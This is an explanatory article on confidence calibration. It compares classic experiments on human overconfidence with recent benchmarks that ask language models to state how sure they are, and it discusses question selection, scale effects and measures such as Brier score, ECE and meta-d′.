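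Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found much the same curves when new subjects took tests made up entirely of hard or easy questions, so luck in people's scores can't fully explain the curves. But choosing questions for their difficulty can itself cause miscalibration.

### Questions chosen to be tricky

According to Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, almost everyone wrongly thinks New York is farther north than Rome. That gives quiz writers a good reason to include the question. They have little reason to ask the same about Berlin and Rome, because most people know the answer.

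In their theory, people who don't know an answer look for a cue. Asked which of two West German cities is larger, someone might recall that only one has a team in the Bundesliga, the top football league. In 1988–89, the city with a team was larger in 91% of such pairs. If people have learned from experience how reliable the cue is, they will choose the city with the team and report about 91% confidence. They will be well calibrated as long as the questions are a fair sample of such pairs.

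Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and the cue gives the right answer for 91 of them. A quiz writer who prefers surprising answers uses all nine exceptions and 21 of the ordinary pairs. People who follow the cue will get 21 of the 30 questions right, or 70%, while still reporting 91% confidence. That confidence would be right for German cities in general, but too high for this quiz.

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 80 students about every pair. The students also answered 50 ordinary quiz questions from an earlier study. A second experiment used 97 different students and a new sample of cities.

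| Questions | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, first experiment | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Random cities, first experiment | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Quiz, second experiment | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Random cities, second experiment | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

Random sampling removed nearly all of the overall overconfidence, but the calibration curve was still too flat. On the city questions in the first experiment, students were underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end, as they would be if their reports were noisy.

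After each block of fifty questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the quiz, these estimates were about one answer too low, although the students' confidence in individual answers implied about seven more right answers than they had. In the second experiment, the instructions said that 70% of the answers marked 70% should be right, and likewise for every other number. Even so, 67 of the 97 students later estimated that some of their 100% answers were wrong. In interviews, most explained that they had been certain of each answer when they gave it, but knew that a few would be wrong and didn't know which.

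So the same people were too confident about single answers and roughly right about the total. The gap between their percentages and their counts shrank by around 12 points when Gigerenzer and colleagues asked for counts after every two answers instead of every fifty. If people simply used percentages and counts differently, the gap should not depend on how many answers a count covers. The researchers concluded that people judge a long series from their experience of similar tests, but judge a very short one partly by remembering how confident they had just been.

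### The overconfidence that remains

Critics replied that the random questions were also easier. The psychologists Griffin and Tversky drew US states at random and asked people to compare their populations, voting rates and levels of education. People were right 49% to 68% of the time, depending on the topic, and were overconfident. Juslin and colleagues list *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, by Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), among several studies that used difficult questions and found overconfidence again.

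Gigerenzer and colleagues tried to account for difficulty by picking fifty city questions that were as hard as the quiz questions. People were as overconfident on these as on the quiz, and the researchers took this as evidence that overconfidence comes from how questions are selected. But a critic who attributes overconfidence to difficulty would have expected the same result.

Juslin and colleagues used much more data, comparing 95 groups of people who had answered selected questions with 35 groups who had answered randomly sampled ones. Mean confidence was 73% in both cases, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was nine points and one point respectively. When they matched harder sets of each kind at about 65% accuracy, overconfidence was ten points on the selected questions and five on the random ones.

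The choice of questions therefore affects overconfidence even when difficulty is equal, but some overconfidence remains on hard questions that nobody picked to mislead. Noise could explain part of those five points.

Predicting basketball games is a cleaner test, because nobody can choose upcoming games for their surprising results. Ronis and Yates found in 1987 that people predicted games less accurately than they answered quiz questions, but were less overconfident about the games. If difficulty alone caused overconfidence, they should have been more overconfident about the games. The inability to select future events for surprising results may also help explain why people are often better calibrated about the future than about trivia.

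Test-takers can learn to expect trick questions. Sieck (2007) describes an experiment in which people got feedback on a few especially tough questions at the start of a test, and were then less overconfident on the rest.

### Fixed cut points on an inner signal

In 1980, Ferrell and McGoey proposed a model of how a private scale becomes a percentage. Ferrell (1995), in *A model for realism of confidence judgments*, restates it for questions with two options. Each option produces an inner impression, and the subject chooses the option with the stronger one. The correct option produces the stronger impression on average, but chance sometimes reverses the order. The subject's confidence depends on the size of the difference between the two impressions. The subject divides the range of possible differences at fixed cut points and assigns a percentage to each interval.

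Ferrell gives an example with cut points at 0.35, 0.57, 0.74, 0.98 and 1.2, in units of the standard deviation of the difference. The subject writes 50% for signals below 0.35, 60% for those between 0.35 and 0.57, and so on up to 100% for those above 1.2. If the subject is right 75% of the time overall, a signal between 0.57 and 0.74 favours the right answer on 6.77% of all trials and the wrong one on 2.80%. Answers marked 70% are therefore right 71% of the time (6.77 / (6.77 + 2.80)).

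The same calculation for harder and easier tests, with the cut points unchanged, gives the following shares right:

| Report | Hard test (60% right) | Medium test (75% right) | Easy test (90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 56% | 61% |
| 60% | 56% | 65% | 76% |
| 70% | 58% | 71% | 84% |
| 80% | 61% | 76% | 90% |
| 90% | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| 100% | 70% | 91% | 99% |

Mean confidence is 74% on the hard test, 77% on the medium one and 86% on the easy one. The subject goes from 14 points of overconfidence on the hard test to 4 points of underconfidence on the easy one while using the same cut points. To stay calibrated, they would have to move the cut points outwards on hard tests, so that a given confidence level required a stronger signal.

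Keren's eyesight test suggests that people don't adjust their cut points to difficulty when they have no warning of how hard the next question will be. His subjects had to find the gap in a briefly shown ring, and he mixed large and small gaps at random. They were right 79% of the time on the large gaps and 67% on the small ones. Ferrell estimated the cut points separately for each gap size and found no significant difference between the two sets.

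The model also offers an alternative to the question-choice explanation. Ferrell estimated the cut points from Juslin's results for randomly chosen questions about countries, then used them to predict the results for questions selected as if for a test of knowledge. The only new information he needed was the share of selected questions answered correctly, 63%. The predictions were quite good, which suggests that the selected questions may have caused overconfidence only because they were harder.

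With five adjustable cut points, the model can match many curves, so a good fit to one set of data is weak evidence for it. Predicting a second set with the same cut points is much stronger evidence. But Ferrell concedes that the model often fails strict statistical tests, and that it doesn't explain why people are usually well calibrated when they get about 75% right. Juslin and colleagues argue that if most of the hard-easy effect comes from luck and the ends of the scale, the model loses its main support.

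### Stretching the log odds

A simpler way to describe a private scale uses only two numbers:

logit(stated) = a + b × logit(true)

Here logit means the natural log odds, "true" is the chance that the answer is right, and "stated" is the reported probability. The value of b stretches or compresses the scale, and a moves every report up or down. Peirce and Jastrow's 1884 formula has the same form, but it omits a and gives an average mark instead of the stated log odds.

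With a = 0 and b = 2, the subject doubles the log odds, which squares the odds. A true 75% is odds of 3 to 1, which become 9 to 1, so the subject states 90%. A true 60% becomes 69%, and a true 90% becomes almost 99%. With b = 0.5, the subject compresses the scale and states 75% for a true 90%.

When a = 0 and b = 2, such a subject is overconfident at every level above 50%. When a = 0.69 and b = 0.5, the subject shows the familiar mixture of overconfidence at lower levels and underconfidence at higher ones. A true 60% is stated as 71%, 80% is stated correctly, and 95% is stated as 90%.

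In the cut-point model, b rises with difficulty. The log odds of being right are 2μx, where x is the strength of the signal and μ is the average amount by which it favours the correct answer. On a harder test, μ is smaller, so a signal of the same strength gives lower odds of being right. The subject still states the same confidence for that signal, so b is larger. Someone with b = 1 on the test with 75% right would have b = 2.7 on the test with 60% right.

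### Recalibration as a test

If a private scale has distorted the numbers without losing the information in them, recalibration should correct them on fresh answers to the same kind of question. For the subject with a = 0 and b = 2, recalibration would change 90% to 75%, and about 75% of the fresh answers with that new label would be right.

The noisy subject also passes this test. The experimenter would relabel that subject's 90% as 80%, and the new label would match the accuracy of the fresh answers. If the noisy subject's reports matched the true chances exactly, the resolution part of the Brier score would be 0.0067. After relabelling, it is 0.0033. Relabelling can't restore the half lost to noise, whereas it recovers all of the resolution under the log-odds rule.

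Asking the same question several times would help to tell the two apart. A noisy subject would give different reports, while a subject with a stable scale would repeat the same one. (People may remember what they wrote last time, which spoils the comparison.)

Trying the new labels on a different task is a stricter check. In the cut-point example, labels from the medium test would turn 100% into 91%, but only 70% of the answers given that label would be right on the hard test. Accuracy at each confidence level changes because the subject keeps the same cut points. Jastrow seems to have moved his cut points when he switched to lighter weights, since the accuracy of each of his marks hardly changed.

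The other two explanations can also produce this kind of failure, so it doesn't identify its cause. If the noisy subject moved to a test where every answer had a 60% chance of being right, answers given with 50%, 60% or 70% confidence would all be right 60% of the time, and the old labels would be wrong. In the first experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, students were right on 90.8% of the random city questions they marked 100%, but on only 72.4% of the quiz questions they marked 100%. Labels from one set of questions would have failed on the other, and either tricky questions or fixed cut points could be the reason.

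### Belief and wording in one number

Even complete success doesn't show what the subject believed, as with the two people who wrote "90%" on the same answers but would have treated a bet differently. The log-odds rule goes straight from the true chance to the stated number and leaves out the belief in between. Suppose a subject's beliefs stretch the true log odds by a factor of c, and the subject's use of the scale stretches the beliefs by a factor of d:

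logit(belief) = c × logit(true)

logit(stated) = d × logit(belief) = c × d × logit(true)

The experimenter can measure only the product of c and d, which is b in the earlier rule. Suppose b is 2 and the subject writes 90% for an answer with a 75% chance of being right. The subject may believe the chance is 90% (c = 2, d = 1), or may believe it is 75% and still write 90% (c = 1, d = 2). The same new labels would correct the stated confidence equally well in either case, on any number of new answers.

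Someone who only wants to use the reports can ignore the difference. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers a person who must form a probability after hearing an expert's, and suggests that calibration can't usefully be defined without reference to that person. They need to know how likely the event is given that this expert said 90%, and they can do without knowing what the expert privately believes.

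A bet tests c as long as the subject wants to win, and a change of scale can alter d without changing c.

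## Asking language models how sure they are

In most experiments on language models, researchers ask for an answer and a percentage, without a bet or a change of scale, and compare the percentages with how often the answers are correct. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did the same with their students. Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of asking in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues' summary of the results, the models were often overconfident, but more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

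### A prompt and its scoring

A typical prompt might read:

> What is absinthe? (A) a precious stone (B) a liqueur (C) a fabric (D) a dance. Reply with one letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that you are right. Write 100 if you are certain and 25 if this is a blind guess.

If the correct answer is B and the model replies "B" and "75", its Brier score for the question is (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625. If it replies "D" and "75", the score is (0.75 − 0)², or 0.5625.

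ffrench-Constant and colleagues used similar instructions in their Confidence Bench. Michael and colleagues asked for more on their multiple-choice questions. The model had to reason in up to 100 words, choose an option, and give every option a probability, with the total adding up to 1. The option with the highest probability counted as its answer. The prompt asked for "an honest reflection of how likely you believe it is" that the answer is correct, but it didn't mention a score or a reward.

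Some replies contain no usable number because the model refuses, writes "maybe" or breaks the required format. Michael and colleagues excluded these replies, including 54 in which the model hedged in words. They then kept only the questions that every model had answered in a readable form. This let them compare the models on the same questions, but it cut one set of logic puzzles from 230 questions to 86.

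ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead replaced each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence. They argued that leaving refusals out would flatter models that refuse mainly when questions are hard. A replaced reply scores 0.1875 on average (0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625). This isn't neutral either. Most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of books, and most of those were about copyright, which has nothing to do with how sure the model is.

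### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning that they committed themselves to a set of analyses in advance. They report that the eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. (Their averages for the separate question sets, weighted by the number of questions, come to about 81% and 72%, so the headline figures must weight the answers differently. The gap is nine points either way.)

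Averaging the eleven models' results on each set gives:

| Question set | Questions | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science quiz | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| Reading comprehension | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
| Logic puzzles | 86 | 84% | 59% | 25 points |
| Ages at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | 7 points |
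| Judging supplied answers | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | 17 points |

Like people, the models show a hard-easy effect, but difficulty isn't the only influence on their calibration. They answered 82% of the trivia questions correctly but were overconfident by ten percentage points, whereas people start to become underconfident at about that accuracy.

The models fell into two groups on the logic puzzles, so the average describes none of them. Four models solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles, which had five options each, and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven solved 29% to 45% but stated 78% confidence on average. A user could therefore learn rather little from a model's stated confidence about whether it was good at these puzzles.

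OpenAI's o3 has the lowest ECE on the trivia, 0.04, but this may be partly luck, because its usual level of confidence happened to be close to its accuracy there. It stated 83% confidence on the trivia and was right 86% of the time. It was 15 to 22 points underconfident on the logic puzzles (82% stated, 97% right), the science quiz (83% stated, 98% right) and the reading questions (76% stated, 98% right).

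For the last set in the table, the researchers supplied the answers themselves, about half of them false, and told the model that it had given them. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, stated 60%. o3 stated 54% and had an ECE of 0.02, but a constant report of 52% would have had an ECE of zero. Michael and colleagues do not report an AUROC that would show how well o3 could tell true answers from false ones.

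### Predicting an age at death

Trow couldn't tell whether his subjects' confidence marks tracked accuracy less closely in geography than in handwriting because the geography questions were harder or because the two tasks were different in kind. LifeEval, a set of questions about age at death from Michael and colleagues, keeps the same kind of question and varies the difficulty, mainly by changing how far off an answer can be and still count as correct.

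The researchers can calculate the true chance that any guess is correct. If the model's guess is 78 and the permitted error is one year, the correct ages are 77, 78 and 79. For each age, they multiply the chance of surviving to it by the chance of then dying at it, and they add the results. A larger permitted error includes more ages, which makes the question easier.

The models were overconfident with one year allowed, stating 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%, but underconfident with twenty years allowed, stating 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. Between these hardest and easiest versions, the true chance rose by 82 points and stated confidence rose by 46. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects also adjusted by about half as much as they needed to.

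Fitting the log-odds rule to these two pairs of averages gives b ≈ 0.44 and a ≈ 0.34. In log-odds, stated confidence would then vary less than the true chance, and the two would match at about 65%. Two points can't test the rule, since a line can always be drawn through them, and the averages hide large differences between models.

Michael and colleagues compared six ordinary chat models with five that their developers market as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They define a question's difficulty as one minus the true probability that the best possible guess is correct.

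| | Average true chance of guesses | Mean confidence | ECE | Extra overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 1.7 points |
| Chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 7.3 points |

The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, so both groups guessed nearly as well as anyone could. They differed mainly in the confidence they attached. The extreme case is Claude Haiku 3, whose overconfidence grew by 10 points for every 10 points of difficulty. This means its confidence hardly responded to the permitted error at all. It could produce a sensible age, but it stated about 80% whether that age had to be right to within one year or twenty. (The chat models also rounded more, giving multiples of 5% in 91% of their replies, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.)

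The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, age and training. The marketing labels are also a rough guide to what the models can do. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers class as a chat model, got 97% right, while the two Claude models in the reasoning group got 42% and 45%.

Some models may also have seen the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' stated reasoning, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 22% of the replies. The figure was 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% for o3, and zero for Claude Haiku 3 and GPT-4o. The hard-easy effect remained after every reply with even weak evidence was removed, but the three reasoning models most familiar with the tables had only 35 to 45 replies left each, too few to say much about them. The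 remaining replies are a better test of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which kept 692 of its 751 and still had an ECE of only 0.037 on them.

Even if a model hasn't memorised life tables, LifeEval measures an unusual kind of confidence. The chance that a 25-year-old man will die between 73 and 83 is a fact about the population, so a model can work it out like any other statistic, without any sense of which of its own answers are reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE on LifeEval, 0.025, but on the trivia, where no table could supply the percentage, its stated confidence was 99% and its accuracy was 85%.

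### Two hundred private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested newer models, with questions that they keep private so that developers can't train on them. There are fifty questions in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and "unknowable" facts. Each of the fifteen models answered all 200 questions three times.

Two models had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five scored worse than 0.1875, the average for someone who guesses blindly among four options and always says 25%. That sounds damning, but Brier scores also depend on accuracy, and a low score is easier to get at 25% right than at 60%. A better yardstick is the score each subject would have got by stating its own overall accuracy every time:

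| | Share right | Brier score | Score for a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

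The models in the bottom five rows scored worse than the blind guesser. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a constant report, so their percentages were of some use. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than a constant report. At the top, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved on a constant report by about twice as much.

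The human baseline is a single volunteer, who had one minute per question and access to the internet. Searching helps with confidence as well as accuracy, since a person who has just found the answer on a page can safely write 100%. The volunteer's published results are also slightly inconsistent, because the figures for the four categories (92%, 88%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not 70.5%. So it would be unwise to conclude from the difference between 0.103 and 0.105 that the best models have overtaken people.

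Confidence Bench shows the effect of reasoning more clearly than the LifeEval comparison, because three of its entries are the same model, GPT-5, with different limits on reasoning. The Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, while accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%. Some extra reasoning seems to have improved the model's stated confidence more than its answers. But the score at the low setting had a standard deviation of 0.016 between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

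### What the unknowable questions test

ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence on "unknowable" questions but were right far more often than that, so by the usual definition they were underconfident. One of the questions asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A model that hasn't seen the kiosk can't know its colour, so 25% looks like the honest reply.

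The answers are evidently not quite unknowable. Some kiosk colours are more common than others, and a person who makes up three wrong options may leave clues to the right one. The volunteer got 28% of the fifty questions right, which is no better than chance, so the models may have used information that the volunteer missed.

Peirce and Jastrow's marks of 0 raise the same difficulty, because a subject may use the lowest mark without claiming to be at chance. Here the prompt gives 25 as the number for a random guess, so a model could learn to write 25 whenever a question concerns an unrecorded detail, without estimating how good its guess is. That habit would still be useful, because a model that wrote 90% about the kiosk would be much more dangerous to rely on. But the category tests whether a model recognises a type of question, not how finely it can judge its chance of being right.

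### Newer models and questions that defeated older ones

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, provides stated-confidence results for more recent models. Each model gives an answer and a confidence in free text, and a second model, o3-mini, extracts both and marks the answer. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard then uses a root-mean-square calibration error:

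RMS error = √[ Σ (n_b / N)(share right in b − mean confidence in b)² ]

This resembles ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. The leaderboard gives the result in percentage points.

When the exam first came out, the models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reported that those two models had significantly lower errors than their predecessors. Among later models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% right with an error of 51, GPT-5.4 Pro got 44% right with an error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 36% right with an error of 47. In late 2026, the two most accurate entries had errors of 39 and 20.

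Part of this improvement comes automatically from higher accuracy. A model that states 95% for every answer has an error of 90 when it is right 5% of the time and 45 when it is right half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 51 is what it would get by stating 97% for every answer. The entry with an error of 20 got about the same share of questions right, 46.5%, so its lower error must come from stating more realistic percentages.

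The results also conflict with those from Confidence Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident in all four categories, with an ECE of 0.069. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, it got 34% right and had a root-mean-square calibration error of 46%, which almost certainly reflects overconfidence. The two error measures differ far too little to explain the conflict.

The way the questions were selected probably explains much of this overconfidence. People who submitted a question had to show that several leading models got it wrong or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. This resembles the selection by quiz writers that Gigerenzer described, with an explicit filter for model errors added. If a model is right on 90% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, keeping only the ones it gets wrong will make it look very overconfident. The newest models weren't used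 in the filtering, but they may make many of the same mistakes as the older ones.

Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's organisers partly replicated this finding and have since released a version that they keep correcting. If 30% of the keys were wrong, a chemist who was always right would score only about 70%.

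However much each cause contributes, no single relabelling of Claude Opus 4.6's percentages would work on both tests, because they would need to be raised on Confidence Bench and lowered on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

### Guessing is a different test

Results on stated confidence are hard to find for the strongest public models of December 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. Scale Labs lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 as a new entry but gives no calibration error for it. Some tests measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but not whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

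The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks language models factual questions without giving them web access, and grades each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions.

This rate mixes how well a model can tell what it knows with how willing it is to answer, so it doesn't measure overconfidence alone. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of fifty questions and a 30% chance on each of fifty others, and can tell the two groups apart perfectly. If it answers everything, it can expect 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, for a rate of 40/(40 + 0), or 100%. If it abstains on the harder fifty, it can expect 45 right and 5 wrong, for a rate of 5/(5 + 50), or 9%. The model that answered everything could still be perfectly calibrated if it stated 90% confidence in each answer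 in the first group and 30% in each answer in the second.

How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, uses questions from Artificial Analysis's test but scores them as right answers minus wrong ones. An answer with a chance p of being right adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, to the score on average. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above 50%, even though up to half of the least certain answers will be wrong.

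Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave more right and more wrong answers. The only change may be that Mythos 5.1 answers at a lower level of confidence than Mythos 5 did. Testing this would require asking both models to state their confidence as a percentage on every question, including those they abstained on.

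### People and models on the same tasks

Few studies have given people and models the same confidence test. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three 2024 models, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with the pattern psychologists have found in people. It found that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. This fits the results for chat models on LifeEval, but it may not hold for newer reasoning models.

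Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert or a layman, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. Stated confidence changed in line with stereotypes, while accuracy stayed the same. So at least part of the stated confidence reflected the assigned role rather than how likely the answer was to be right. A person playing a role might do the same, but people taking a quiz don't normally change roles between questions.

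The order of the questions mattered too. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* asked models for their confidence first, then separately for the answer. This significantly reduced overconfidence and made the models' confidence vary with difficulty more like people's. Perhaps a model that has already written an answer tends to continue with text that supports it. Peirce recalled using the same order in his own experiment, with the confidence mark given before the answer.

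Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article, describes another comparison, in which researchers asked people and four language models to predict how well they would do at trivia, at forecasting American football games and Academy Awards, and at a picture-guessing game. Both groups tended to overestimate their performance. Gigerenzer similarly asked students to estimate how many questions they had answered correctly, but after every fifty questions rather than beforehand. The students were roughly right about their totals even when they were too sure of single answers, so a model that errs on one measure may not err on the other.

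Don Moore, who co-wrote the LifeEval study, designed two further comparisons in 2026. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (2026), Moore planned to ask people and models to say how likely they think each possible value of a quantity is. They are overprecise if the spread they report is narrower than the true one, even if their best guess is exactly right.

In the second comparison, people and models guess how others answered a survey, as in the game show *Family Feud*, then estimate their own scores and everyone else's. *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, a listing on the Social Science Prediction Platform, invited researchers to predict the outcome until 30 November 2026 and gives no results. The design separates overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, which can't be told apart from a percentage beside a single answer.

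## Experiments that change the confidence scale

Experimenters can change the confidence scale, keep the questions the same, and check whether the stated confidence converts from one scale to the other. If subjects were simply reporting a probability, changing the scale would change only the units. A subject who writes 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 would write 16 on a scale from 0 to 20, and 92 on a scale from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty). If the numbers don't convert this way, they depend partly on the scale and not only on what the subject believes.

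### Words, round numbers and end points in people

Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993), in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, changed the scale from numbers to words. Each person chose a small vocabulary of phrases and placed them on a scale themselves, because people attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. A shared list would have mixed up what people believed with how they used language.

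The probability scores were nearly identical for words and numbers under all three payment schemes. But people were more overconfident when they reported their confidence in words, and they used the middle category more often with numbers. The scores could still match because a small shift in confidence barely changes the squared error. Raising every report of a perfectly calibrated subject by five percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the Brier score.

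People who can write any whole number from 0 to 100 also tend to choose multiples of five and ten. If a calibrated subject's reports are spread over the scale, rounding them to the nearest ten adds only about 0.0008 to the Brier score. Rounding is a bigger problem when nearly all the reports end up on the same two or three numbers.

The end points of a scale can also hide information. Baranski and Petrusic's scale went below 50%, so subjects could report that they had just made a mistake. If it had started at 50%, as most two-choice scales do, those reports would have looked like guesses.

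### Six models and thirteen scales

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested language models on thirteen confidence scales. Their six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models from Meta and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. The tests used 1,000 exam questions from the MMLU set, 1,319 mathematical word problems, and 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

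The model had to give an answer and a whole number. The bottom of the scale meant "no confidence at all" and the top meant "absolute certainty", but the prompt didn't define the numbers in between as chances of being right. A model guessing among four options could reasonably write 0, although its chance of being right would be 25%.

On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. The Llama models gave 90 most often, while GPT-5.2 and the larger Qwen model gave 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right.

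On the exam questions, GPT-5.2 gave 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 in 61% of its replies on the 0–20 scale. It seems to have still favored multiples of five, rather than dividing its answers on the 0–100 scale by five. Dividing would have turned each multiple of five into a whole number on the shorter scale, so GPT-5.2's 95 would have become 19. However, 20 was also the top of the scale, which may be why GPT-5.2 sometimes chose it.

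Unusual ranges weakened the preference for multiples of five but did not remove it. About a fifth of the whole numbers from 0 to 73 are multiples of five, but they made up 71% to 83% of the replies on that scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. Some of these may have been ordinary percentages from a model that did not follow the instruction.

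Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 left the reports crowded near the top. Correct rescaling would produce some crowding, since 95% becomes 98 on a scale from 60 to 100. The share of the available range that the reports cover is a better test, because correct rescaling would leave it unchanged. For GPT-5.2, the middle 90% of reports covered 12.4% of the range on the 0–100 scale and 7.2% on the 60–100 scale. The share also fell for the other five models.

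Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often particular numbers appear in training text. In the two models whose output probabilities they examined, probability was also concentrated on multiples of five. This fits their explanation, but they didn't count the numbers in the training text.

They mainly recommend a 0–20 scale, which they found best for all six models and for an older Llama model added for this comparison. People supposedly do best with five to seven categories, according to the rating-scale research they cite. The evidence for 0–20 rests mostly on a measure called meta-d′, so it matters how they calculated it.

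### How meta-d′ works

AUROC tends to be higher on easier tasks, even if the subject is no better at judging its own answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the extreme case of a subject that performs at chance. Its right answers are lucky guesses, so its confidence can't be used to separate them from the wrong ones. Meta-d′ allows for this by comparing how well the subject's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the best separation its task performance would permit.

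Suppose a subject has to sort sentences into positive and negative ones.

1. **Measure performance on the task.** The subject calls 84% of the positive sentences "positive" (the hit rate), and 16% of the negative ones (the false-alarm rate). The function z turns each share into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1 − (−1) = 2.
2. **Work out the ideal confidence ratings.** The theory assumes that each sentence produces an inner signal with some random noise, and that the average signals for the two kinds of sentence are d′ apart. An ideal subject is more confident when the signal is further from the midpoint. If it reports high confidence beyond one standard deviation, it does so for 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones.
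3. **Find the ideal subject that matches the real ratings.** Suppose the real subject reports high confidence for 59% of its right answers but 26% of its wrong ones. An ideal subject would produce those ratings if its d′ were only 1.4, so the real subject's meta-d′ is 1.4.
4. **Divide meta-d′ by d′.** The ratio is 1.4 / 2, or 0.7. On Fleming and Lau's interpretation, 30% of the evidence behind the answers was lost when the subject rated its confidence.

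With more than two confidence levels, a program searches for the meta-d′ that best fits all the ratings. The standard program, which Maniscalco provides in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, requires counts of how often the subject gave each response to each kind of stimulus, not just a record of which answers were right.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the standard method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models classified sentences into one of two categories, such as positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks in line with d′, while the ratio did not differ significantly. Meta-d′ is meant for this kind of comparison, but every task used the same confidence scale.

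### The formula behind the 0–20 result

Dai and Wang define meta-d′ differently:

meta-d′ = z(share of right answers above a confidence cut) − z(share of wrong answers above it)

Fleming and Lau call this quantity type 2 d′ and warn against it. Its formula assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width. The standard theory assumes that the signals behind the answers follow such curves, and if they do, confidence can't. The value of type 2 d′ therefore changes when a subject merely becomes more or less willing to report high confidence.

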